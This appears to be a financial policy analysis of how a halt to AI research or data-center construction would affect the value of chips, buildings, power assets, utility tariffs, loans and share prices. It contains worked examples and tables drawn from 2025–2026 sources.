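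The oldest chips would probably lose the most value under a research halt. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how owners normally extend a chip's life by moving it to less demanding tasks as it ages. If labs could no longer use the newest chips for research, those chips would go straight to serving customers and push older ones into work that pays less.

A construction halt would cut research demand for chips in the same way, but it would also stop or limit the supply of new ones. The table shows how much that supply limit could change the value of the $100 billion of chips when they are new. The figures are based on eight years of service, a halt that lasts all eight years, a 10% discount rate and the fall in margins described in the previous section.

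| | Immediate change in earnings | Yearly fall afterwards | Value, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | none | 30% | 100 |
| Narrow halt | −5% | 30% | 95 |
| Research halt, new chips keep improving | −39% | 30% | 61 |
| Construction halt, earnings fall half as fast | −39% | 15% | 88 |
| Construction halt, earnings hold steady | −39% | 0% | 134 |

Owners would break even if the yearly fall in earnings slowed from 30% to about 10%. Whether it slowed that much would depend on how strict the cap was and whether customers kept wanting more inference. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, factories could keep producing up to the cap, so some better chips would still arrive.

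Recent shortages suggest that limited supply does help chips hold their value. H100 rents rose in early 2026 even though a much better chip was already on sale, and SemiAnalysis noted that higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life. In China, where US export controls restrict supply, black-market prices for banned Nvidia chips more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. In both cases, however, buyers were free to train models, whereas a construction halt would restrict supply after removing some of the keenest buyers.

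Owners' reported profits might fall even if their chips held their value. A fast-growing company has mostly young chips, which earn far more than the depreciation it records on them. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash a fleet earns when the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. Investors could mistake this change for a loss in the chips' value.

A temporary halt would also bring only a temporary gain from slower obsolescence. Chipmakers could keep designing during a construction halt and release several years of improvements when it ended. Owners who had valued their old chips on the assumption that nothing better was coming could then lose in a few months what they would otherwise have lost over years.

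## What would happen to the buildings, power supply and chip factories?

At a discount rate of 10%, a new AI chip left idle for three years would lose about three-quarters of its value, while a new data-center building would lose only about a quarter. The chip's earnings shrink by 30% a year, so it would be idle when it could earn the most. The building can earn a steady rent for 30 years, so the delay would cost its owner little more than the interest on the money invested. Power plants and transmission lines are more like the building. A short halt would hurt their owners mainly where nobody else could use them, while a permanent one could waste decades of service.

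The table gives typical lives and rough American costs from around 2025.

| Asset | Typical life | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center shell | 30–40 years | $2–3 million per megawatt |
| Cooling | 15–25 years | $2–3 million per megawatt |
| Electrical equipment and backup power | 15–30 years | $5–6 million per megawatt |
| Substation | 30–50 years | $0.1–0.3 million per megawatt |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 30–40 years | $2–2.5 million per megawatt |
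| Nuclear reactor | 60–80 years (supply contracts often 20) | $2 million per megawatt to restart, about $15 million new |
| High-voltage transmission line | 50 years or more | $3–6 million per mile |
| Advanced chip plant | Building 30 years or more, machines 5–15 | $20 billion or more |

The shell, cooling and electrical equipment of a one-gigawatt data center cost about $11 billion, less than a third of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a complete site with its chips.

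### Dense halls and powered land

American developers had 8 gigawatts of data centers under construction in early 2026, and tenants had leased 73% of that capacity, according to Commercial Observer's *Data Centers Continue to Vacuum Up the Investment Dollars* (2026), which cites the property firm JLL. The other 2.2 gigawatts had no tenant. That was a small risk while vacancy rates were below 5%, but a halt would increase it.

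The newest data-center halls suit few tenants outside AI. By 2027, a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Such a rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers and can weigh more than a pickup truck. The hall therefore needs a strong floor, heavy power cables and pipes that bring liquid coolant to every rack. A company that hosts websites or stores files typically needs about 10 kilowatts per rack and cools its machines with air.

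Suppose a hall holds 250 AI racks of 120 kilowatts each, or 30 megawatts in total. Replacing them one for one with ordinary racks would cut the draw to 2.5 megawatts, 8% of the load the owner had paid to supply and cool. Landlords usually charge by the kilowatt, so the rent would fall by about the same proportion. The owner would also have to install air cooling.

Another AI company could use the hall almost as it stands, so under a research halt the best tenant would be one that serves existing models. If the hall is still empty, someone has to buy chips for it. At the rent of $2 an hour and running cost of $0.50 assumed earlier, an H100 that works all year earns about $13,100. Its buyer needs about $12,400 to cover a 30% fall in value and a 10% return on the $31,000 price. If a research halt lowered rents by 29%, the chip would earn only about $8,100. Few companies would then order more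 until chipmakers cut their prices by about a third, so some halls could stay empty even though the law allowed their owners to fill them.

A construction halt would leave those halls without chips until it ended. If new generations of chips stopped arriving, finished halls would also remain suitable for longer. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, so a hall built for one generation of chips may not suit the next.

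If no AI tenant wanted the building, the owner would be left with the land and its grid connection. In Northern Virginia, the largest data-center market, land with access to power sold for roughly $2–4 million an acre in 2025. At three megawatts per acre, that is about $1 million per megawatt, or roughly a tenth of what the building and its equipment cost. Remote land is far cheaper, so the connection would make up nearly all of a remote site's remaining value.

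Grid connections are valuable because they are slow to get. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, report waits of more than five years in some American regions. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. But many of these are solar farms and batteries, and a line built to supply a data center may not have room for the power they would send out. A halt would also remove the buyers in the greatest hurry, so connections would lose some of their scarcity value just as owners tried to sell them.

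### How much power the industry is adding

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects about 1,000 by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The increase equals 59 gigawatts of continuous demand. The outlook also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). The United Kingdom's peak demand is about the same. In some of the fastest-growing markets, planned data centers would need more power than the entire market's current peak demand, according to Eastmoney's Chinese summary of the outlook (*国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026).

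Developers will not complete all of these projects, even without a halt. S&P Global (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that American utilities and planners may be overestimating the growth of data-center demand by almost 40%. Investor-owned utilities still expected to spend $1.1 trillion over five years to meet growing demand from all sources.

A narrow or research halt would remove little of the power demand from data centers already running, because chips moved from training to inference keep drawing power. Growth in demand after 2027 is much less certain. A construction halt would stop most of that growth, although power companies would already have started building to supply it.

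Much of this equipment would still be useful. A power plant on the main grid can supply homes, factories and electric cars, and coal plants that utilities have kept open for data centers could close. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks for data centers. Other buyers are waiting for the same equipment and could take some of it.

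A company that agrees to buy nuclear power can lose money on the contract even when the electricity has other uses. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner is restarting to supply it. Suppose Microsoft no longer needs the power, and take invented prices of $100 per megawatt-hour under the contract and $60 on resale. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, Microsoft loses about $263 million a year, but the reactor keeps running and supplies other customers.

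### Power plants beside the data center

On-site power plants are at greater risk of being stranded, especially where no transmission line runs nearby. The IEA estimates that 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable without the grid, a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses. A one-gigawatt data center would therefore need 1.3–1.7 gigawatts of generators, which would cost $2.6–4.3 billion at the prices in the table.

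If the data center closed, a 50-mile line to the grid might cost $150–300 million, much less than the plant itself. But the owner would need permission to connect, and the regional grid might lack the capacity to take the power. Moving the generators could be easier. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines, so the owner should be able to sell used ones, though a halt would shorten those waits and lower resale prices. Batteries would be even easier to move because they come in containers.

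Most of the planned on-site plants are not yet under construction. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, gives 70 gigawatts proposed but only 5.6 gigawatts under construction. At the table's prices, the plants under construction will cost about $11–14 billion. A halt in 2027 would leave more plants half built than a halt today.

Developers often choose on-site power because they can get it sooner. Newkirk and colleagues compared grid connections, on-site gas, and solar farms with batteries across the continental United States. They added the value of the computing lost while waiting for power to each option's energy cost. By that measure, a solar and battery system wired for direct current was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, although it was rarely the cheapest on energy cost alone. A halt would reduce the value of lost computing, which would weaken the main reason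 to build such systems. Existing systems would still be cheap to run because they need no fuel, and their solar panels last about 25 years.

### "Bubble or Nothing"

*Bubble or Nothing* (2025), by Advait Arun of the American think tank Center for Public Enterprise, examines what would happen to data centers and energy projects if the AI boom collapsed. Arun summarizes the argument in Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom*. AI companies sell very similar products, which holds down prices, and the chips they borrow against lose value quickly. A tenant may have to replace its chips several times during one data-center lease. If it runs out of cash and lenders refuse to help, it breaks the lease and sells its chips, which lowers the value of other companies' chips. The landlord then struggles to refinance its construction loan, and the largest technology companies buy what is left.

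Arun expects regulated utilities to cancel planned nuclear and combined-cycle gas plants. Companies that sell power on competitive markets would do worse, because they have no captive customers to cover their costs. Gas plants beside data centers might rarely run. Solar farms, batteries and the smaller gas plants that run only at peak times would hold up better, because they can meet changing demand more cheaply.

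The report's premise now looks weak. Arun compared more than $560 billion of investment in 2024 and 2025 with just $35 billion of AI revenue and blamed the gap on a lack of consumer demand. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in $17 billion a quarter, and the industry was short of computing power. A training halt would also leave existing revenue in place at first, whereas Arun's crash begins when expected revenue fails to appear. The report's analysis of energy projects depends less on the cause, because a power plant that loses its main customer faces the same problem whether the customer went bankrupt or the law stopped it from installing chips.

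Arun proposes that governments buy the grid connections of failed data centers and offer them to manufacturers, but warns that manufacturers could not pay nearly as much as hyperscalers. Governments could also take over unfinished energy projects, as the New York Power Authority has done with more than 7 gigawatts. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *What happens to data centres when the AI bubble pops* discusses governments buying the data centers. These plans could preserve useful assets, but taxpayers would bear the risk that nobody wanted them.

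### What electricity customers would pay

A utility has to build substations and lines before a data center opens. It recovers the cost over many years, largely through monthly charges for each kilowatt of demand. If the demand never appears, other customers usually pay the difference through higher rates. Many American utilities have therefore introduced large-load tariffs, which require very large customers to pay a minimum charge whether or not they use the power.

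AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, had agreed to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030. That equaled Central Ohio's entire demand in 2023, and developers had proposed another 30,000 megawatts (News From The States). In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered the company to write special terms for data centers (PUCO, 2025).

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites of 25 megawatts or more. The developer of a 1,000-megawatt data center first pays $100,000 for a study of the grid. It then signs an agreement to repay all of AEP Ohio's building costs if it cancels the project before connection or delays it by more than a year.

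Once connected, the data center must reserve at least 500 megawatts in the first year, 650 in the second, 800 in the third and 900 in the fourth, then the full 1,000 for eight years. Each month it pays for at least 85% of the reserved capacity, even if it uses no power. The minimum under the previous tariff was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

The customer must also provide collateral or a guarantee worth half its total minimum charges over the 12-year contract, unless it has a high credit rating and plenty of cash. After the ninth year, it can leave by paying an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges. Only three years of the contract remain by then, so leaving early saves it nothing.

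This data center reserves 10,850 megawatt-years over the 12 years (a megawatt-year is one megawatt for one year). The table shows how much AEP Ohio could recover if the site opened but never drew power.

| What the data center does | Capacity it pays for | Capacity left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Pays every minimum charge | 9,223 megawatt-years (85%) | 1,628 (15%) |
| Pays the old 65% minimum for the same period | 7,053 (65%) | 3,798 (35%) |
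| Pays nothing, and AEP Ohio takes the collateral | 4,611 (42.5%) | 6,239 (57.5%) |
| Pays nothing and has given no collateral | 0 | 10,850 (100%) |

At a hypothetical charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, the unpaid amounts would be $195 million, $456 million, $749 million and $1.3 billion. These are upper limits on what other customers would pay, because AEP Ohio could sue for unpaid charges or give the capacity to another customer. The $1.3 billion case is also unlikely, since only financially strong companies may go without posting collateral.

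A halt would affect every data center at once, so finding another user would be much harder. In an order quoted by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, the regulator wrote that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks", and it seems to have had this kind of event in mind. The tariff lets a customer transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, but few would want it during a halt. The customer also cannot sell that capacity at a profit, which limits what a stranded grid connection in Ohio is worth to its owner.

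The tariff has two larger gaps. It exempts data centers that already had contracts, which probably account for most of the 4,000 megawatts AEP Ohio had promised to connect. It also covers the grid but not the power plants, because separate companies generate and sell electricity in Ohio. S&P Global considers those companies more exposed than regulated utilities to a fall in AI demand.

In Virginia, Dominion owns both the grid and many of the power plants. In 2025 it proposed a 14-year minimum contract and an exit fee, according to EPRI. In November 2025, the state regulator approved a version that requires large customers to pay for at least 85% of their contracted grid capacity but only 60% of their contracted generation. Dominion's other customers therefore remain exposed to the cost of new power plants.

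AEP Ohio cannot keep exit fees and seized collateral as extra profit. According to Power Magazine, it must record them as a liability, add interest and propose to the regulator what to do with the money. This prevents the company from recovering the same transmission costs twice. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for household customers, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement and proposed terms that would have shifted more of the cost to households.

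Households could also gain from a halt where power is scarce, because wholesale prices should fall if fewer data centers competed for electricity. In places with plenty of spare capacity, though, large steady customers help pay for the grid, and losing them would raise everyone else's bills.

### Chip and memory plants

A research halt would reduce orders for new chips by a much larger percentage than it reduced demand for computing. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing to triple in 2026. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing and orders 200 more to reach 300 a year later. If a halt cuts the computing it needs by 29%, it needs only 213 units and orders 113, or 44% fewer. If it had planned to grow by 40% or less, it would need no new chips that year. This calculation leaves out the replacement of old chips and any extra demand from lower prices. Makers of turbines and cooling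 equipment would be exposed in the same way.

The most advanced production lines can make other chips. TSMC uses the same families of manufacturing processes for accelerators, phone processors and laptop chips, and it can switch a line to another existing design within months. But demand for other chips would limit how much capacity could be reused. In 2024, phones brought in 35% of TSMC's revenue and high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 51%. Phone buyers could not replace a large share of AI orders unless prices fell a great deal. Machines make up most of a plant's cost and would lose value while idle, though the building and its clean rooms could be used for later generations of chips.

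Advanced packaging lines have fewer alternative uses. They join an accelerator to its memory on a single base, a step that phone chips and most laptop chips don't need. Some server processors and networking chips use similar methods, but in much smaller numbers.

Memory plants would be partly reusable. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking layers of ordinary memory chips, called DRAM. They could switch the silicon wafers back to ordinary DRAM for computers and phones, but much of the stacking and testing equipment would get little use. Each wafer yields about three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of high-bandwidth memory. If a fifth of the industry's wafers went into high-bandwidth memory and all of them switched back, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 25%. If 44% of them switched back, it would rise by 11%.

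In a shortage, buyers would welcome that extra supply, and the IEA expects high-bandwidth memory to remain scarce through at least the end of 2027. In a weaker market, it could be ruinous for the manufacturers, who lost billions of dollars in the 2023 glut. Suppliers have so far been cautious about building new factories, according to currentclimatedp. That caution limits how much investment a halt could strand.

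Some suppliers also ask customers to pay in advance. Suppose a memory maker builds a $10 billion production line after a chip designer prepays $3 billion toward future deliveries. If a halt then ends the orders and the line is worth $6 billion making ordinary memory, $4 billion is stranded, however the companies divide the loss. If the prepayment is nonrefundable, the chip designer loses $3 billion and the memory maker $1 billion. If the memory maker has to return the money, perhaps because a construction halt has made delivery illegal, it loses the whole $4 billion. It would also have to raise $3 billion in cash for the refund, because it has already spent the prepayment on the plant.

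## Who has lent the money, and what secures the loans?

About 40% of the money borrowed for AI in 2026 went to the largest cloud companies, whose other businesses could repay it even if they never trained another model. The rest went mainly to data-center developers, neoclouds and companies set up for a single project. Their lenders usually depend on a tenant's rent for repayment. A halt would threaten that debt if the tenant is a lab that needs fast growth to pay its bills and no stronger company has guaranteed the rent.

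### Why the largest companies started borrowing

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came in the last three months, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had capital expenditure above the cash its business brought in.

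Companies can cover such gaps by using savings, selling shares or borrowing. Alphabet has raised $84.75 billion from new shares, stopped buying back existing ones and sold a 100-year bond, according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026). Meta issued its first bond in August 2022 and now owes bondholders about $109 billion. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to fund about a third of their 2026 capital expenditure with debt, up from 27% in 2025 (*How AI debt is reshaping the credit market*, 2026).

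The companies could reverse much of this by building less. Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter after $51.4 billion of capital expenditure, so its operations brought in about $42 billion in cash. If a halt led Alphabet to cut construction, it could use much of that cash to repay debt, apart from what it owed on orders it couldn't cancel.

### How much debt there is

The US Federal Reserve found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026) gives a market estimate of $599 billion by late November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. The two totals are based on different definitions, and the Fed's excludes some private placements, according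 to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Kind of financing | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | over $305 billion expected in 2026 |
| All investment-grade AI bonds | about $368 billion in 2026 |
| US high-yield technology bonds | $27.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Securitized data-center debt | over $30 billion forecast for 2026 |
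| Large US banks' exposure | close to $1 trillion, including some utilities |
| Leases signed but not yet started | $1.14 trillion at seven companies in mid-2026 |
| Private credit | no reliable total |

The first row is a Bank of England estimate from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), and the second is from EconoTimes. The high-yield figure is from White & Case's *US AI-linked issuance brightens in divergent global high yield picture* (2026), and the securitization forecast is from Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026). The bank figure is from the Fed, and the lease figure is from Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026). The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some financing twice.

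Rating agencies consider investment-grade borrowers unlikely to default, while high-yield or "junk" borrowers pay higher interest because they are riskier. Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks. It typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank's construction loan, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. In a securitization, investors buy claims on the rent from a group of properties. Stodden and Dignacco, of the fund manager T. Rowe Price, note that securitization suits data centers that already bring in cash, so it finances little construction.

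The Fed puts outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. If this total covers the same kinds of debt as the $680 billion borrowed in 2026, borrowers took on about 60% of it that year. They have had little time to repay it, so many loans would still be near their full size if a halt came in 2027.

The Fed figure of more than $3 trillion also reported in headlines is a total of future obligations, not debt. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt it from seven companies' filings and found $1.93 trillion in contracts to buy chips, energy and other supplies, $1.14 trillion in leases that had not started, and $115 billion in guarantees for other companies. The leases matter to lenders because a developer can borrow against a large company's promise to pay rent.

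Some lenders were already becoming cautious. According to Goldman Sachs, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in large AI bond sales early in 2026, but only about half as many did so by the end of the second quarter. Debt sold by 17 of 23 data-center joint ventures had risen in yield since the sale, which means its price had fallen.

### Hyperscaler bonds

Meta or Alphabet must repay its ordinary bonds whatever happens to its data centers, and it can use income from advertising, cloud services or any other source. The bondholders have no claim on any particular chip or building.

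Some of these bonds will long outlast the equipment they pay for. Rijo reports that Meta sold €9 billion of bonds in November 2026, of which €5 billion falls due in 2038 or later, including €1.5 billion in 2065. But Meta can afford the interest. At 7.5%, the highest rate on its recent dollar bonds, interest on its entire $109 billion of debt would be $8.2 billion a year. Meta spent more than four times that on capital expenditure in the third quarter alone.

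A halt might even raise the price of hyperscalers' bonds. Zach Ablon of Goldman Sachs, who sells corporate debt to investors, can imagine these bonds rising if capital expenditure slowed, presumably because the companies would issue fewer new bonds and have more cash to repay existing ones. His colleague Amanda Lynam estimates that the hyperscalers could borrow about $2 trillion more and still keep investment-grade ratings.

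### Meta's Louisiana project

A special purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes the usual arrangement in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Investors provide part of the money and lenders provide the rest. The technology company takes a minority stake and signs a lease, and its rent repays the lenders. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because most of the debt stays out of the technology company's accounts.

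Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture building Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns the other 20%. The project raised about $27 billion from private lenders, according to IESE Insight. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, although Meta can extend it. Lenders would not normally lend so much for so long against such a short lease.

Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. Cape Fear Advisors puts the guarantee at $28 billion, slightly more than the debt. Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when the vehicle's debt and the guaranteed value are both $24 billion. If a halt has reduced the campus's value to $14 billion, Meta bears the loss by paying $10 billion, and the lenders can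 recover everything.

Lenders to the project therefore rely mainly on Meta, much as Meta's own bondholders do. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. If a halt made a payment likely, Meta could suddenly have to record the cost.

### Oracle's borrowing for OpenAI

Oracle has less income from other businesses than the four largest builders. In 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. It sold $18 billion of bonds that September and raised another $30 billion in February 2026, according to IESE Insight. Its bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including its long-established database business. But S&P rated Oracle BBB in late 2025, only two steps above junk, and a default by OpenAI would put that rating at risk.

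Oracle has also kept some debt out of its own accounts. The developer of two large sites in Texas and Wisconsin borrowed about $38 billion on the strength of Oracle's leases. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the developer, and the developer repays its banks. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, so the banks would be at serious risk only if Oracle also got into financial trouble. Oracle's shareholders and bondholders would be affected much sooner.

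### The $35 billion platform for Anthropic

In June 2026 Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a platform to finance AI computing. For its first project, they sought about $35 billion of debt to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). A special purpose vehicle buys the chips and leases the capacity to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders.

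The lenders' second source of repayment is the conditional support Broadcom has promised. Cape Fear Advisors put Broadcom's guarantees for other companies at $29 billion at the middle of the year. As a last resort, the lenders could sell the chips, but these are TPUs, which would have fewer buyers than Nvidia chips. Google would be an obvious buyer, but in a research halt it would have spare chips too.

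The platform's sponsors want it to support more than 20 gigawatts of projects by 2028. At $35 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. A halt in 2027 would probably come before they had borrowed most of that money.

### A chip-backed loan during a halt

CoreWeave helped make chips accepted collateral. It borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and about $7.5 billion in 2024 from groups that included Blackstone and the investment firm Magnetar. In such loans, a subsidiary owns the chips and holds the contract with the tenant. The tenant's payments cover running costs first, then interest and repayment, and the parent company gets what is left. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips.

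Chips lose value fast, so a loan that leaves a large sum to repay at the end is dangerous. Morgan Stanley reported in June that chip financing was moving toward shorter loans that borrowers repay in full over the term (Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500bln in 2026, Morgan Stanley says* (2026)).

Suppose a neocloud buys about 32,000 H100s for $1 billion, using $300 million of its own money and a $700 million loan at 10% interest, repaid in five yearly payments of $185 million. A lab agrees to pay $380 million a year for five years, or about $1.34 an hour for each chip. After $140 million in running costs and the loan payment, the neocloud has $55 million left each year. The loan and contract terms are invented, but the chips cost the same to buy and run as in earlier examples, and their value also falls by 30% a year. A research halt lowers their value by a further 39%, in line with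 the fall in owners' margins estimated earlier.

| Millions of dollars | At purchase | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan balance | 700 | 585 | 459 | 320 | 168 |
| Chip value without a halt | 1,000 | 700 | 490 | 343 | 240 |
| Chip value under a research halt | 610 | 427 | 299 | 209 | 146 |
| Lender's loss if the tenant defaults during the halt | 90 | 158 | 160 | 111 | 21 |

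Without a halt, the chips are always worth more than the loan, though by only $23 million after three years. Under a research halt, they are worth less than the loan throughout, but the lender loses nothing as long as the lab keeps paying. The neocloud could still make its loan payments if the lab negotiated its fee down by up to about 14%.

The lender loses money if the payments fall short, the neocloud cannot make up the difference, and the chips sell for less than the loan. If that happened after one year, the chips would be worth $273 million less than without a halt. The neocloud would absorb the first $115 million, because its chips had been worth that much more than the loan. The lender would lose the other $158 million, or 27% of what it was owed. Renting the chips to someone else would not avoid the loss, because they would earn about $171 million after running costs in the following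 year at the new market rate, and less each year after that.

If many lenders seized chips and sold them at once, prices would fall further, and another 20% drop would raise this lender's loss after one year to $244 million. A narrow halt that lowered the chips' value by 5% would still leave them worth more than the loan at every date in the table. If scarcity kept up the price of working chips, a construction halt could leave the lender safer than no halt.

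### Suppliers that fund their own customers

A guarantee from the chip maker can reduce a lender's risk. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, the Fed reported that GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that secure loans, and that such deals often come with an investment in the borrower. The chip maker gains a sale, and the borrower can get a cheaper loan.

In August 2026, Nvidia made the largest known guarantee of this kind, covering up to $105 billion at a campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia must pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Google, which supplies Anthropic with computing and owns some of its shares, has similarly backed Anthropic's leases on a data center in Kentucky. Brinsa, in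 *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (2026), notes that such a guarantee can also give the guarantor rights to the data center's capacity.

These promises are growing quickly. Alphabet's guarantees rose from $51 billion at midyear to $98.5 billion by the end of September. Adding that increase and Nvidia's promise to Cape Fear Advisors' count of $115 billion brings the seven companies' total to about $267 billion, if all the figures cover the same kinds of support.

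A single event can cost a supplier money in several ways. Suppose a chip designer invests $2 billion in a lab, guarantees $5 billion of debt for the lab's new data center and earns a $4 billion profit on the chips inside it. A halt then bankrupts the lab, and lenders recover only $2 billion of the guaranteed debt by selling the equipment. The chip designer has to pay them the other $3 billion and also loses its $2 billion investment. This $5 billion loss is more than its profit on the chips. It also loses the lab's future orders, and its other customers are probably ordering less because of the halt.

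A guarantee normally gives a lender two sources of repayment that are unlikely to fail together. When the guarantor earns its profits by selling to the same group of labs, a halt weakens both. The lenders may still be repaid in full, because Nvidia and Alphabet are far stronger financially than the tenants they support. But the guarantors would then bear much of the loss, and investors may have considered their bonds and shares safer.

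### Which loans would survive a research halt

The table ranks the main borrowers from least to most exposed, assuming contracts stay in force and companies can keep serving existing models.

| Borrower | What repays the lenders | Likely result of a research halt |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Income from the whole company | Lenders repaid in full |
| Vehicles and finished data centers with hyperscaler tenants | Rent, sometimes with a guarantee | Lenders repaid; the tenant may pay for unused space |
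| Oracle | Its software and cloud customers, including OpenAI | Repayment likely, but a downgrade possible |
| Vehicles that serve labs and have a strong guarantor | The lab's rent, then the guarantor | Much of any loss falls on the guarantor |
| Neoclouds and developers with lab tenants and no guarantor | The lab's payments, then the chips or building | Lenders lose money if the lab defaults |
| Developers with no tenant | Rent from a tenant they have yet to find | Lenders lose money on many projects |

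A neocloud with a long contract from Microsoft belongs near the top of this ranking, whatever its own credit rating. US sales of high-yield, or junk-rated, bonds for AI infrastructure reached $26.6 billion in the first four months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026). One joint venture, Meridian, raised $5.7 billion in a single sale in April. The risk of these bonds varies a lot depending on who has signed or guaranteed the lease.

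In the lower half of the table, repayment depends on whether existing models bring in enough revenue. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this revenue could easily cover the cost of the machines that run the models. If less than a third of its $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 went on serving customers, as in the first half of the year, that work cost under $3.3 billion and brought in most of the quarter's $17.0 billion of revenue. Even if AI prices fell sharply, the revenue would still cover the chips in use.

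Capacity that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received would be much harder to pay for. Its commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 total about $381 billion, or $117 billion a year. Annual revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion, and it would have to grow by more than 70% just to cover those payments, with nothing left for staff. Sales might grow that much without better models, but a lender who financed a 2028 data center was probably counting on new models to produce the revenue.

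## How far do share prices depend on continued scaling?

Shareholders depend on growth more than lenders do. A lender can collect at most the loan and its interest, while a shareholder has a claim on part of whatever profit remains, for as long as the company lasts. Share prices therefore reflect profits that investors expect the company to make many years from now. A halt could remove those profits even if all existing chips stayed in use.

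### How growth enters a share price

The table shows the value of a hypothetical chipmaker in four possible futures, using a discount rate of 10%. The company will earn $100 billion next year and pay all of it to shareholders. In the first future, profit grows by 30% a year until the fifth year and then levels off.

| Profits | Value today, billions of dollars | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
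| Grow by 30% a year until year 5, then level off | 2,426 | – |
| Stay at $100 billion for two extra years, then grow in the same way | 2,179 | −10% |
| Stay at $100 billion for good | 1,000 | −59% |
| Drop to $56 billion for good | 560 | −77% |

The companies in the first and third rows earn the same amount next year, but investors would pay 24 times that profit for the growing company and 10 times for the other. More than half of the growing company's price comes from future growth. The last row applies the 44% fall in chip orders estimated earlier for a research halt.

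Shareholders' losses depend heavily on how long the halt lasts. Losing two years costs them only a tenth of the company's value, because growth is only delayed. A halt with no end date could cost them well over half.

Slower growth would leave the companies that buy the chips with more cash. If Alphabet had halved its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, it would have had about $17 billion of cash left over instead of a $9 billion shortfall. The direction of its share price in a halt would depend on whether investors valued that cash more than the later profits the new data centers would have earned.

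### What the companies are worth

Nvidia was worth about $3.35 trillion at the close on December 4, 2026, down from close to $6 trillion two months earlier. The December figure combines the intraday price and market value in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) with the closing fall of 7.81% in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

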